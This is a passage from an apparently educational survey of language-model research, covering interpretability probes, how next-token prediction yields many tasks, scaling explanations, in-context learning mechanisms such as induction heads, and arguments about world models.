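Hewitt and Manning trained their probe on sentences with known trees, so the probe might have learned some of the syntax itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measured how serious this problem can be. In its control task, each word in the vocabulary has a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears, so a probe can succeed only by memorising the labels. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

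A linear probe trained to identify parts of speech from ELMo's representations scored 97.2% with real labels and 71.2% on a control task with random labels. The difference, called selectivity, was 26 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. Because the network learned random labels almost as well as real ones, its high accuracy was weak evidence about what ELMo had learned. In finding the word that each word depends on, one neural probe did slightly better with random labels than with real ones.

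*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) applies the compression idea to probes. It measures how short a description of the labels can be, given the activations, which penalises a probe that has to memorise. *Perturbed Masking* (2020) uses no trained probe. It measures how much hiding one word changes BERT's representation of another, then builds a tree from these influences. The trees were 31.5 to 41.7 points more accurate than trees from a BERT with random weights. On one of the two test sets, however, they were only modestly more accurate than trees made by simply linking each word to its neighbour.

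Even a perfect probe can't show that the model uses what the probe finds. To test that, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the predictions change, as Radford and colleagues did with the sentiment unit. *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019) describes such a test on Gulordava's LSTM, in which Lakretz and colleagues held a few particular units at zero and the network's accuracy on agreement fell towards chance.

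Later methods did this for information spread over many units. In 2021 Yanai Elazar and colleagues removed whatever a linear probe could use to detect a property, such as part of speech, and measured how much worse BERT's word predictions became. How well a probe could detect a property did not predict how much BERT relied on it. In the same year Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues altered BERT's activations so that a word appeared to be inside or outside a relative clause. BERT's choice of verb changed as English grammar requires, which is good evidence that it uses at least some of the syntax that probes find.

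Such experiments can also mislead, because a model may store the same information in more than one place. *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that removing a single direction from the activations doesn't test whether the model needs the information, because a new probe trained on what remains may still find it.

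## How one objective contains many tasks

Developers had to fine-tune BERT and GPT-1 on labelled examples of each task. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu et al., 2019) tested whether GPT-2 could perform tasks without this fine-tuning. The paper argued that web pages already contain demonstrations of many tasks, so a model that predicts the pages well enough has to learn the tasks too.

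### Tasks inside ordinary text

A program built for a single task estimates $p(\text{output}\mid\text{input})$. In a general system, the output also depends on the task, so the system needs to estimate $p(\text{output}\mid\text{input},\text{task})$. The task, input and output can all be written as one sequence of text, such as "translate to French" followed by an English sentence and its French translation. A model that learns to predict such sequences learns to translate, even though no label marks which part is the answer.

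Web pages rarely state the task this explicitly, but some contain examples of it. One article in GPT-2's training data quotes a Canadian politician's French, "Mentez mentez, il en restera toujours quelque chose", and then gives the English, "Lie lie and something will always remain". Suppose a model that can't read French gives the word "Lie" a probability of 1/1000, while a model that can read "mentez" gives it 1/2. The loss on that word is 6.9 for the first model and 0.7 for the second, so training rewards learning some French.

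Supervised training would score only the translation, while pretraining scores every token:

$$L_{\text{all tokens}}=L_{\text{translation}}+L_{\text{everything else}}$$

Each $L$ here is a sum over tokens, not an average. A model that gave the right probabilities at every position would minimise both parts. So a model that minimises the prediction loss also minimises the loss on each task in the text.

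This argument assumes a perfect model, one that has reached the minimum of the training objective. Radford and colleagues call the setting "slightly toy" and say that the practical problem is whether training gets near that minimum. In their early experiments, large models learned several tasks this way, but much more slowly than with direct supervision. The minimum also depends on what people write. If most of the translations on the web were bad, the best predictor would produce bad translations.

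### What GPT-2 could do

To get varied but readable text, Radford and colleagues collected pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three "karma" (roughly, net upvotes). Their dataset, WebText, had just over 8 million documents and 40 gigabytes of text. The largest model they trained on it had 1.5 billion parameters. Without any further training, it set records on seven of eight standard tests of language modelling, but its results on other tasks were mixed.

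| Task | GPT-2's score | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about a passage | 55 | 89 for people |
| Summarising news articles | 21.4 | 21.0 for three random sentences from the article |
| Translating English to French | 5 | Slightly higher for word-by-word substitution |
| Translating French to English | 11.5 | 33.5 for the best system trained without paired translations |
| Answering factual questions | 4.1% correct | 30 to 50% for systems that search documents |

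(The first four rows score overlap with human-written text on scales that go up to 100.)

The question-answering result is the most impressive, because GPT-2 matched or beat three of four earlier systems that had trained on more than 127,000 question-and-answer pairs. But it often used shortcuts, such as answering a "who" question with any name from the passage. Its summaries also confused details, such as how many cars were in a crash.

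The summaries are still some of the best evidence for the argument. To get GPT-2 to summarize an article, Radford and colleagues added "TL;DR:" after it, short for "too long; didn't read", which people online often put before a summary. When they left it out, the summaries scored 6.4 points lower. Nobody had trained GPT-2 to treat those characters as an instruction, so it must have learned the association from web pages.

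The French result surprised Radford and colleagues because they had filtered out non-English pages, leaving only about 10 megabytes of French. Earlier research on translation without paired examples had used around 500 times more. For translation and factual questions, the prompt included a few solved examples, which is called few-shot prompting. The results were promising, but Radford and colleagues concluded that GPT-2's performance without task-specific training was still far from usable. Smaller versions of the model did worse.

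### From separate skills to a smooth curve

If lower loss comes from learning separate skills, it may seem odd that loss falls so smoothly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, offer an explanation. They assume that skills and facts come in discrete units, which a model has either learned or not, and that models learn the most frequently useful ones first. They also assume that the frequencies follow a power law, so that the $k$-th skill is needed for a fraction of predictions

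$$p_k\propto\frac{1}{k^{\alpha+1}}$$

In the simplest version, each prediction depends on one skill, and learning any skill lowers the loss by the same amount wherever that skill is needed. After a model has learned the first $n$ skills, the removable loss that remains is proportional to the total frequency of all the others:

$$\sum_{k>n}p_k\;\propto\;\int_n^\infty \frac{dk}{k^{\alpha+1}}=\frac{1}{\alpha\,n^{\alpha}}$$

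A power law in how often skills are needed produces a power law in the loss. If every skill uses the same number of parameters, the number of skills learned, $n$, grows in proportion to model size, which gives a scaling law like those published in 2020 and 2022.

For example, suppose $\alpha=1$, so the second skill is needed a quarter as often as the first and the third a ninth as often. Suppose also that each skill lowers the loss by 1 unit wherever it is needed.

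| Skills learned | Removable loss left | Drop from learning one more skill |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.058 | 0.0050 |
| 20 | 0.030 | 0.0014 |
| 40 | 0.015 | 0.0004 |
| 80 | 0.008 | 0.0001 |

Each doubling of the number of skills halves the remaining loss. Learning the 11th skill removes about 9% of the remaining loss, but learning the 81st removes only about 1%, so the individual steps soon look like a smooth curve on a chart. Real text seems to have a much longer tail of rarely needed skills. For Pythia, a family of public language models, Michaud and colleagues measured an $\alpha$ of about 0.083, which means that doubling the model's size removes only about 6% of the loss.

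The mechanism works on data designed for it. Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on 500 puzzles whose frequencies followed a power law. In each puzzle, the network had to determine whether the sum of three particular bits was odd or even. Loss on each puzzle dropped suddenly, usually earlier for more common puzzles, while the average loss over all the puzzles fell smoothly.

The evidence from real language models is weaker. Michaud and colleagues grouped 10,000 of the smallest Pythia model's predictions by which parameters they would change in training, and found groups for skills such as continuing a numbered sequence. The group sizes fell off with an exponent of -1.24, while the theory predicts -1.08, but the measurement is uncertain by at least 0.2. Most tokens also improved at several model sizes, which could mean that each token depends on many skills or that learning isn't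 discrete. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption was probably that everything models learn comes in discrete units. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory predicts the effect of network size well but usually underestimates how fast loss falls with more training steps. The theory is a good explanation of how a smooth loss curve could hide sudden gains, but it is not yet established that language models learn this way.

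### Tracing skills back to the text

GPT-2's translations suggested that a model can learn from accidental examples. *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (Briakou, Cherry and Foster, 2023) tested this directly, using the training data of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. The search found more than 30 million pairs of translated sentences, covering English and 44 other languages, in only 0.34% of the passages in the data.

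They then trained smaller models on similar data, replacing more and more of the foreign-language material with other text. The table gives scores for translating French, German, Spanish and Italian into English with no examples in the prompt.

| Training text | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 12.5 | 24.0 |
| Without translation pairs | 5.1 | 22.2 |
| Also without other mixed-language passages | 3.9 | 22.4 |
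| English only | 1.1 | 17.3 |

Removing the pairs cut the smaller model's score by more than half, although they were in only 0.5% of its training examples. The larger model lost much less, 3 points out of about 30 with five examples in the prompt. So a larger model seems to get more from weaker clues. The 17.3 in the last row is less impressive than it looks, because the filters missed some foreign text and the languages share an alphabet and many words with English.

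Translation pairs are close to ready-made answers, so learning from them might be little more than lookup. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for the sources of simple mathematical reasoning in two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They estimated how much each of 5 million training documents had raised or lowered the probability of the model's answer to a question. Retraining without each document would measure this directly but take far too much compute, so they used a gradient-based approximation.

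The answers to factual questions appeared in the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one. For reasoning questions, the figures were 7% and zero. Their most influential documents tended instead to show how to solve that kind of problem. When the question asked for the slope of a line between two points, for example, they included a JavaScript function that computes slopes and an exam question about the formula. Documents that helped with one slope question also tended to help with others that used different numbers.

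This suggests that the models had learned a procedure from the text instead of memorising answers. The study's main weakness is that 5 million documents are a small sample of the training data, so the models could have relied on rare documents outside it. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely, partly because the sample contained the answers to steps in 13 of 20 arithmetic questions, and those documents had little influence. The study also used easy questions that the models usually got right, so it can't show that harder reasoning works the same way.

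### When the right answer is unlikely text

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) raises the main objection to the idea that next-token prediction simply contains the other tasks. A person who can decode a message by moving each letter back 13 places in the alphabet can also do it with 12, whatever the message says. The paper predicted that language models' success would depend on the shift and the message, because their training rewards producing probable text.

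The argument uses Bayes' rule:

$$p(\text{output}\mid\text{input})\propto p(\text{input}\mid\text{output})\;p(\text{output})$$

In a cipher, only one output fits the input, so $p(\text{output})$, the probability of the decoded sentence as ordinary text, shouldn't matter. But a model that decodes imperfectly will treat several outputs as possible. If the letters favour "chanted" over "changed" by 20 to 1, and ordinary English favours "changed" by 100 to 1, the model will prefer "changed" by 5 to 1. (The odds are invented, but GPT-4 did make this mistake, writing that names "were changed for security reasons".)

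GPT-4's accuracy depended heavily on how probable the correct answer was as text:

| Task | Probable answer | Improbable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding a 13-letter shift | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | 97% | 53% |
| Swapping each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | 83% | 2% |

The improbable answers were strings such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"

Accuracy also depended on how common the task was. People in online forums use the 13-letter shift to hide spoilers, so it appears far more often on the web than most other shifts. In the 2024 journal version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, GPT-4 scored at least 50% on the three most common shifts (1, 3 and 13) and below 3% on the other 22. Given a 12-letter shift of "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning", it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for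 the apocalypse yet."

These results are consistent with the argument about the shared minimum, since a perfect predictor would decode every cipher correctly. They show that a real model can be far from that minimum on rare material, where mistakes add almost nothing to the average loss. McCoy and colleagues don't claim that language models can't do these tasks. They mostly asked for answers without step-by-step reasoning, and Claude 3 did well on some rare shifts, which suggests that it had learned a more general method.

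Reasoning training reduced the problem. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on a preview version of OpenAI's o1. It did almost as well on rare versions of the tasks as on common ones, though a gap reappeared on harder problems. Accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% to 92%, depending on how probable the answer was. Even where accuracy was equal, o1 sometimes used more reasoning tokens on the rare version. For example, it formed acronyms from the second letters of words almost perfectly, but used far more tokens than when it used the first letters. Much stronger reasoning models have come out since 2024, so these scores are a poor guide to how often current systems fail on such tasks.

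### Whether common tasks crowd out rare ones

A model with limited capacity can't learn everything in its training text, and minimising average loss favours what is useful most often. The corrected Chinchilla formula implies that more data can't fully make up for a small model. With unlimited text, a 70-billion-parameter model would still have a loss of 1.899, because more text doesn't reduce the penalty for its size. A model with ten times as many parameters would reach 1.886 with 14 trillion tokens. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument in general form, notes that the formula may not hold at such extremes, and investigates what the smaller model fails to learn.

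According to one explanation, a small model misses rare and complex tasks, even ones it has the capacity to represent. Each rare example in training changes the parameters slightly in a useful direction. But a small model still makes errors on common tasks, and the updates that fix them undo the change before the next rare example arrives. A larger model can learn the common tasks well, after which they produce only weak updates, so what it learns from rare examples can accumulate.

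Huang and colleagues tested this in language models by training networks of 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with invented tasks. In one, 100 arbitrary tokens had a hidden order, and the model had to learn which of two tokens came first. Half of the 10,000 possible pairs never appeared in training, so memorising examples wasn't enough. Larger models learned the tasks at much lower frequencies in the training data than smaller ones did.

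Models also learned a task less well when they saw 100 examples together in every hundredth batch than when they saw one example in every batch, although the total number was the same. We would expect this if models forget between examples. In a 20-million-parameter model, updates from ordinary text often overlapped with the direction that the task needed, while in a 1-billion-parameter model they barely interfered.

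Common tasks crowd out rare ones, but less as models grow. This supports the case that next-token prediction scales, since extra compute widens the range of tasks a model learns without anyone designing a component for them. But building a larger model can be an inefficient way to learn one particular task. Huang and colleagues suggest that adding more examples of the task may be more efficient, and reinforcement learning can later make a model more likely to produce worked solutions that are rare in the training text. Huang and colleagues tested models only up to 4 billion parameters, on very short tasks, so we can't infer from their results how rare a skill can be before a frontier model fails to learn it.

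## In-context learning as a learner produced by pretraining

If a task is too rare in the training text for a model to learn, the model may still be able to do it when the prompt includes examples. Suppose a prompt reads "apple → glorp, hammer → vint, banana → glorp, saw → vint, pear →". Most people would write "glorp" next, and a good language model also gives "glorp" a high probability. It can't have learned to pair fruit with "glorp" from its training text, because both "glorp" and "vint" are invented words. Researchers call it in-context learning when a model gets better at a task from examples in the prompt, with no change to its weights.

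It is hard to say how much the model learns from such a prompt. The examples show that "glorp" goes with fruit and "vint" with tools, but the model could already tell fruit from tools after pretraining.

### GPT-3's few-shot results

In-context learning became widely known through GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, over 100 times as many as GPT-2. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) typically gave the model 10 to 100 solved examples, as many as fit in its 2,048-token context. Some of their tests were puzzles that people rarely write down, such as recovering "succession" from "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n". The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

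| Task | No examples | One example | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing characters inserted between letters | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 |
| Unscrambling all but the first and last two letters | 8.9 | 25.9 | 39.7 |
| Restoring a word with rotated letters ("lyinevitab") | 3.7 | 21.7 | 37.9 |
| Reversing a backwards word | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The first three rows are good evidence that GPT-3 learned something from the prompt, since it could rarely do these tasks without examples. With examples, it also got every two-digit addition right, 80% of three-digit additions and about 25% of four-digit ones. Brown and colleagues searched the training data for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found only 17. Some of GPT-3's wrong answers came from failing to carry a 1, which suggests that it was attempting the calculation.

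On SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, GPT-3 scored 71.8 with 32 examples per task. A fine-tuned BERT scored 69.0, and the best fine-tuned system scored 89.0. GPT-3 did no better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences.

Larger models also benefited more from the examples. Averaged over 42 benchmarks, accuracy without examples rose steadily with model size, but accuracy with examples rose faster. The 13-billion-parameter version got two-digit addition right only about half the time. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, in-context learning first appeared at around 100 billion parameters, but the required size has kept shrinking as methods improve.

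### Why predicting text should produce it

GPT-3 can learn from examples in its prompt, though nobody trained it specifically to do so. Documents contain many repeating patterns, such as a character's name, the order of columns in a table, or a list of words with their translations. A model that picks up these patterns from the first half of a document will predict the second half better, so training rewards any internal procedure that does this.

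*When Context Sticks* (2026) describes the result as two loops. In the outer loop, gradient descent changes the weights over many documents. In the inner loop, the model adapts its activations to a single prompt while the weights stay fixed. (Solomonoff's ideal predictor also learns only from the sequence it is reading.)

A broader measure of in-context learning is how much the loss falls from early to late in a document. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, found that the loss was about 0.4 lower at the 500th token than at the 50th, which makes the perplexity about a third lower. This measure includes simple gains, such as predicting that a name will come up again, along with anything more sophisticated.

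### Inferring the task from the examples

One explanation is that the model uses the examples in a prompt to identify a task it learned in pretraining. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) assumes that each training document has a hidden concept, such as "short biography", which affects all its sentences. To predict the document well, a model has to infer this concept, and it can also infer the concept shared by the examples in a prompt.

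Their example is "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was". Suppose that only two tasks are possible: $A$, giving the person's nationality, and $B$, giving their occupation. If $S$ stands for the examples, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(A\mid S)=\frac{P(A)\,p(S\mid A)}{P(A)\,p(S\mid A)+P(B)\,p(S\mid B)}$$

The probability of the next word $y$ after the new name $x$ is then a weighted average over the two tasks:

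$$p(y\mid S,x)=P(A\mid S)\,p(y\mid x,A)+P(B\mid S)\,p(y\mid x,B)$$

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that task $B$ (occupation) starts out nine times as likely as task $A$ (nationality), and that the correct nationality has a probability of 1/2 under $A$ and 1/20 under $B$. Each example that gives the correct nationality then multiplies the odds of $A$ by ten.

| Examples seen | Probability that the task is nationality | Probability of "Polish" |
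|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 53% | 29% |
| 2 | 92% | 46% |
| 3 | 99% | 50% |

Real prompts contain unusual transitions, such as a jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi" that would be rare in a biography. Xie and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, a model can still infer the task from enough examples if each one provides more information about the task than these transitions obscure. Inference can also take few tokens even when there are many possible tasks. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, describes a later error bound of $\log(N)/\tau$ for $N$ possible components and a context of length $\tau$. With 1,000 components and a length of 100, the bound is about 0.07.

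To test the theory, Xie and colleagues generated artificial documents from five hidden concepts. Transformers and LSTMs trained on these documents learned from examples in prompts, and did better with more and longer examples. Networks trained on only one concept, or on random transitions between tokens, did not learn from the examples. In-context learning also failed on prompts from concepts absent from training. The theory therefore explains well how a model can recognise a task it saw in training, but not how it could learn a new one.

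The networks were not ideal Bayesian learners either. Reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points, although order shouldn't matter to a learner that treats the examples as independent.

### How an induction head continues a pattern

Olsson and colleagues looked for the mechanism inside the network. They found that transformers develop induction heads, which are attention components that continue a sequence "A B ... A" with B. Suppose that a story mentions "Tamsin Orrell" and later reaches "Tamsin" again, and that each name is one token. The network can predict "Orrell" in three steps:

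1. In an early layer, one attention head copies information about each token into the position after it. The position of "Orrell" now also contains the information that "Tamsin" came just before.
2. In a later layer, at the second "Tamsin", the induction head looks for positions that follow an earlier "Tamsin", and finds "Orrell".
3. The head copies "Orrell" forward and raises its score as the next token.

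This works for any A and B, even random tokens that have never appeared together before, so it is a small algorithm rather than a table of memorised phrases. Continuing the fruit-and-tool prompt needs a looser version that matches similar tokens, so that after "pear" the model predicts what followed "apple" and "banana".

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers. In those with at least two layers, induction heads formed abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens, just as in-context learning improved sharply. Ordinary one-layer transformers can't form induction heads and learned little from context. When the researchers let each position's attention key include information about the previous token, in-context learning appeared in one-layer models too, and appeared earlier in deeper ones. In small models made only of attention layers, removing the induction heads eliminated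 almost all in-context learning.

Induction heads can also make predictions worse. In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, a model with newly formed heads got better at predicting the end of "Dursleys" but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" earlier in the text.

Olsson and colleagues had only correlational evidence for large models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a direct test on pretrained models. Removing induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on artificial token sequences and badly hurt a 3-billion-parameter model, while removing the same number of other heads did little. However, few-shot tasks may depend more on heads that produce a compact representation of the task. When Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt compared these with induction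 heads in 2025, they found that few-shot accuracy depended mainly on the heads that represent the task, especially in larger models. Many of those heads had started out as induction heads, so pattern copying may be a step towards a more abstract mechanism.

### Fitting an equation without changing the weights

Language tasks make it hard to tell learning from recall, so some researchers turned to problems where they know the best possible answer. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, trained a small transformer on number sequences instead of text. Each sequence had its own hidden rule, a list of 20 random weights $w$. The transformer was given inputs $x_i$ with their outputs $w\cdot x_i$ and had to predict the output for a new input. Least squares, the standard method, finds the rule exactly after 20 examples. The transformer's error was 0.02 after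 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, where always guessing zero gives an error of about 1.

Memorisation can't explain this, because even the best match among the 32 million rules the transformer saw in training would have given an error of about 0.2. The transformer also performed fairly well on prompts unlike those in training, for example when the examples and the new input came from different regions.

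Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) asked in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* which method such networks use. One-layer transformers behaved most like a single step of gradient descent, though the match was not very close. Those with two to four layers behaved most like ridge regression, a version of least squares that favours small weights, and those with eight or more matched least squares. A probe could recover the estimated weights from the later layers.

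There is a simple connection between attention and gradient descent. Start with all the weights at zero and take one gradient step of size $\eta$ on half the average squared error over $N$ examples. The prediction for a new input $x$ becomes

$$\hat y=\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}y_i\,(x_i\cdot x)$$

An attention layer can compute this sum directly. It weights each earlier output $y_i$ by $x_i\cdot x$, the dot product of the earlier input and the new input, and adds up the results. For example, take the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), a new input of 3 and a step size of 0.4. The prediction is (0.4/2) × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 6, which is correct for the rule "double the input".

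The construction requires attention without its usual softmax, the function that turns comparison scores into weights that add up to 1. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022), von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues trained single layers of this kind, which matched one gradient step almost perfectly. Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent.

In these experiments, researchers supplied only a prediction task, and training found a learning algorithm. That fits Sutton's preference for methods that discover knowledge over methods with knowledge built in. But the researchers trained these networks on regression problems, and von Oswald and colleagues expect their results to explain only part of a complex process. In 2023 Lingfeng Shen and colleagues compared in-context learning with gradient descent in LLaMA-7B, a real language model. The two responded differently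 to the order of the examples. It is therefore doubtful that gradient descent explains in-context learning in language models, though it is well supported as an explanation for small regression networks.

### What the training data must be like

Whether a transformer learns to use its context depends heavily on its training data. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) trained networks on sequences of eight images of handwritten characters, each with a number label, followed by a ninth image to label. A character always had the same label during training, so the network could either memorise the labels or look for the same character earlier in the sequence. Each test sequence used two unfamiliar characters and randomly labelled one 0 and the other 1, so the network had to use the context.

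In-context learning needed "bursty" data, in which a character tended to appear several times in one sequence. It also needed many rare characters, and improved as their number rose from 100 to 1,600 and then to 12,800. Both conditions make sense because a recent example of a rare item helps much more than memorising it. Text has both properties. For example, a surname may be rare on the web but appear dozens of times in one article. According to *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026), in-context learning takes much more training to appear without such properties, or doesn't appear at all.

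Networks that got better at using context usually got worse at remembering labels. They did well at both when a few characters were very common and most were rare, in roughly the proportions of words in natural languages. LSTMs failed to learn in context from the same data, although they had beaten transformers on Xie and colleagues' artificial documents. The transformer's advantage therefore seems to depend on the kind of pattern in the data.

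In-context learning also depends on the variety of pretraining tasks. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers on regression problems with a fixed number of hidden rules. With up to about 64 rules, the transformer behaved like a Bayesian learner limited to those rules, so it did badly on new ones. With more rules, it began to solve unseen problems. The main threshold lay between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ rules (about 16,000 and 33,000). Below it, training on more examples per rule pushed the transformer towards the training rules, while above it, more examples led towards ridge regression, which works for any rule.

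This result complicates the argument that a perfect predictor would also be the most capable model. When training covers a finite set of rules, a learner that considers only those rules achieves the lowest possible training loss. The transformer solved new problems because it did not reach that minimum. Adding layers or widening the network also raised the threshold, so a larger model may need more varied data before it generalises.

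*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) offers an explanation for when networks switch strategy. It treats a network's behaviour as a mixture of a memorising predictor, which considers only the tasks seen in training, and a general one. The memorising predictor fits the training data better but is more complex, because it must store every task. Networks therefore tend to use the general strategy first and may switch to memorising with more training. The switch takes disproportionately longer as the variety of tasks grows.

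Chan and colleagues also saw some networks lose in-context learning as training continued. In Olsson and colleagues' language models, however, it rose suddenly and then stayed roughly level. The difference may be because web text is far more varied than Chan and colleagues' artificial datasets.

### Recognising a task or learning one

Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learned new tasks from its prompts or recognised tasks it had learned in training. They thought the answer probably varied by task, since GPT-3 must have learned to translate during pretraining but may have learned to unscramble words from the examples. *In-Context Language Learning* (2024) points out that a few translated sentences can get a model to translate English into Spanish but don't contain enough information to teach it Spanish.

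In 2022 Sewon Min and colleagues found strong evidence for recognition. They replaced the labels in prompts with random ones, so a positive film review might be labelled "negative". Accuracy barely fell on a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks across 12 models, including GPT-3. The models seemed to use the examples mainly to infer the format, the possible labels and the kind of text. In *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (2023), Wies, Levine and Shashua also conclude from a theoretical analysis that in-context learning is more about identifying a task than learning it.

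In-context learning can't consist only of recalling tasks from pretraining, because a model can't already know which inputs an invented label such as "glorp" applies to. In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) measured predicted probabilities as well as accuracy and found that predictions almost always depended on the labels in the prompt. Models could learn truly new tasks, but they struggled to fully overcome preferences from pretraining, such as the usual meanings of "positive" and "negative" when a prompt swaps them.

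Short prompts were part of the problem. In 2024 Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave Gemini 1.5 Pro hundreds or thousands of examples in a single prompt. The model could then override preferences from pretraining and learn numerical functions, and it performed about as well as with fine-tuning. In 2025 Adrian de Wynter concluded from a large set of experiments that in-context learning counts as learning but generalises to unseen tasks only to a limited extent. Accuracy varied widely even between tasks with similar formal structure.

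Pretraining therefore produces a learner with strong priors about the tasks it will face. It needs few examples when a task resembles something in its training text, and many more when the task is unfamiliar or contradicts that text. It is general in that one model can learn many kinds of task, but it doesn't learn them all equally well.

### When the context ends

A model that has worked out what "glorp" means from examples in one conversation won't know the word in the next unless someone supplies the examples again. Critics object that a system whose weights never change after training isn't really learning, and Sutton considers continual learning essential.

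Within a single context, fixed weights matter less than they seem to. In 2025 Benoit Dherin and colleagues showed that the effect of a context on a transformer layer can be written as a change to its weights. Suppose that attention passes the vector $a$ to a weight matrix $W$ when there is no context, and $a+d$ when there is. Then

$$W(a+d)=\left(W+\frac{W d\,a^{\top}}{\|a\|^{2}}\right)a$$

The examples therefore have the same effect as a small temporary update to $W$. But this follows from simple algebra that holds for any nonzero vector $a$, and the update is different at each position. It shows that a change in activations can replace a change in weights, but the effect doesn't last.

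Developers can get around the problem by giving the model more to read. Context windows have grown from GPT-3's 2,048 tokens to a million or more, and an AI agent can save notes in a file and read them again later. This preserves information, but the model doesn't get better with practice, because it has to work out what the notes imply each time it reads them.

Changing the weights would be a fuller way to make learning last. *Nested Learning* (2025) proposes networks in which some parts update often and others rarely, so that new information can pass from short-term into longer-term memory. Also in 2025, Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues trained a model to write its own study notes on a passage and then fine-tune on them. Without the passage in its context, the model then answered 47.0% of questions correctly, compared with 33.5% after fine-tuning on the passage alone. The fine-tuning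 was ordinary next-token prediction on ordinary text, so the objective itself does not prevent lasting learning. Forgetting was the harder problem, since accuracy on earlier passages fell as the model learned later ones.

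## Whether predicting text requires a model of the world

The "glorp" prompt works only because the model can already tell fruit from tools. The case for next-token prediction assumes that a model learns far more than this about the world from text. Researchers call what it learns a world model, meaning an internal representation of the state of things and how that state changes, which the model uses to predict. According to *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), a world model should ideally be a homomorphism, meaning that relations between things in the world also hold between their representations.

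### The detective novel

The best-known argument comes from Sutskever, who gave it in a conversation with NVIDIA's chief executive the day after GPT-4 came out. In the transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he imagines a detective novel with a complicated plot. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone together and says that the culprit's name is... The next word is the name, and Sutskever argues that a model which gets better at predicting such words understands the text better. The argument has five steps:

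1. Some words depend on the situation that a text describes, as the culprit's name depends on who could have committed the crime.
2. Word statistics alone can't predict these words well, because every suspect's name has already appeared many times.
3. A model that does predict them well must represent the situation and work out what follows from it.
4. Training rewards better prediction, so it pushes models towards such representations.
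5. Today's models predict text very well, so they have such representations.

Sutskever calls text "a projection of the world". In Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever*, he says predicting the next token well means understanding the "underlying reality" that produced it.

Predicting the culprit's name correctly barely changes the total loss on the novel, just as predicting the final diagnosis barely changes the loss on a medical report. The argument therefore holds only if the same understanding also helps predict many other words, such as those about who is lying or who was in the library. A model could also name the culprit more often than chance without solving the crime, by guessing the least suspicious character.

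The argument also combines three claims that need different evidence: that a perfect predictor would need a world model, that lowering the loss pushes a model towards one, and that current models have one. Current models predict imperfectly, so they may lack a world model even if a perfect predictor would need one.

### Perfect and nearly perfect prediction

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) proved a version of the claim about perfect predictors for worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them, such as a board game or a street map. They count a model as having recovered such a world if it can generate exactly the sequences that the rules allow. A model does this if and only if it is always right about which tokens can come next, because a sequence is legal when each of its tokens is legal after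 the ones before it.

The theorem concerns only a model's output, so it doesn't show how the model would store the rules. It also fails for models that are merely close to perfect. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a version of Connect Four with seven columns and, say, 1,000 rows, in which two players drop discs until the board is full. A move is legal unless its column is full. Suppose that a model ignores the game and always gives each column a probability of 1/7. Each column can hold from 0 to 1,000 discs, and only one of those 1,001 possibilities makes it full, so the share of positions in which every move is legal is

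$$\left(\frac{1000}{1001}\right)^{7}\approx 0.993$$

The model is given no information about the board, yet all its moves are legal in over 99% of positions. When the players choose columns at random, its loss is also very close to the minimum.

### Tracking more than the next token

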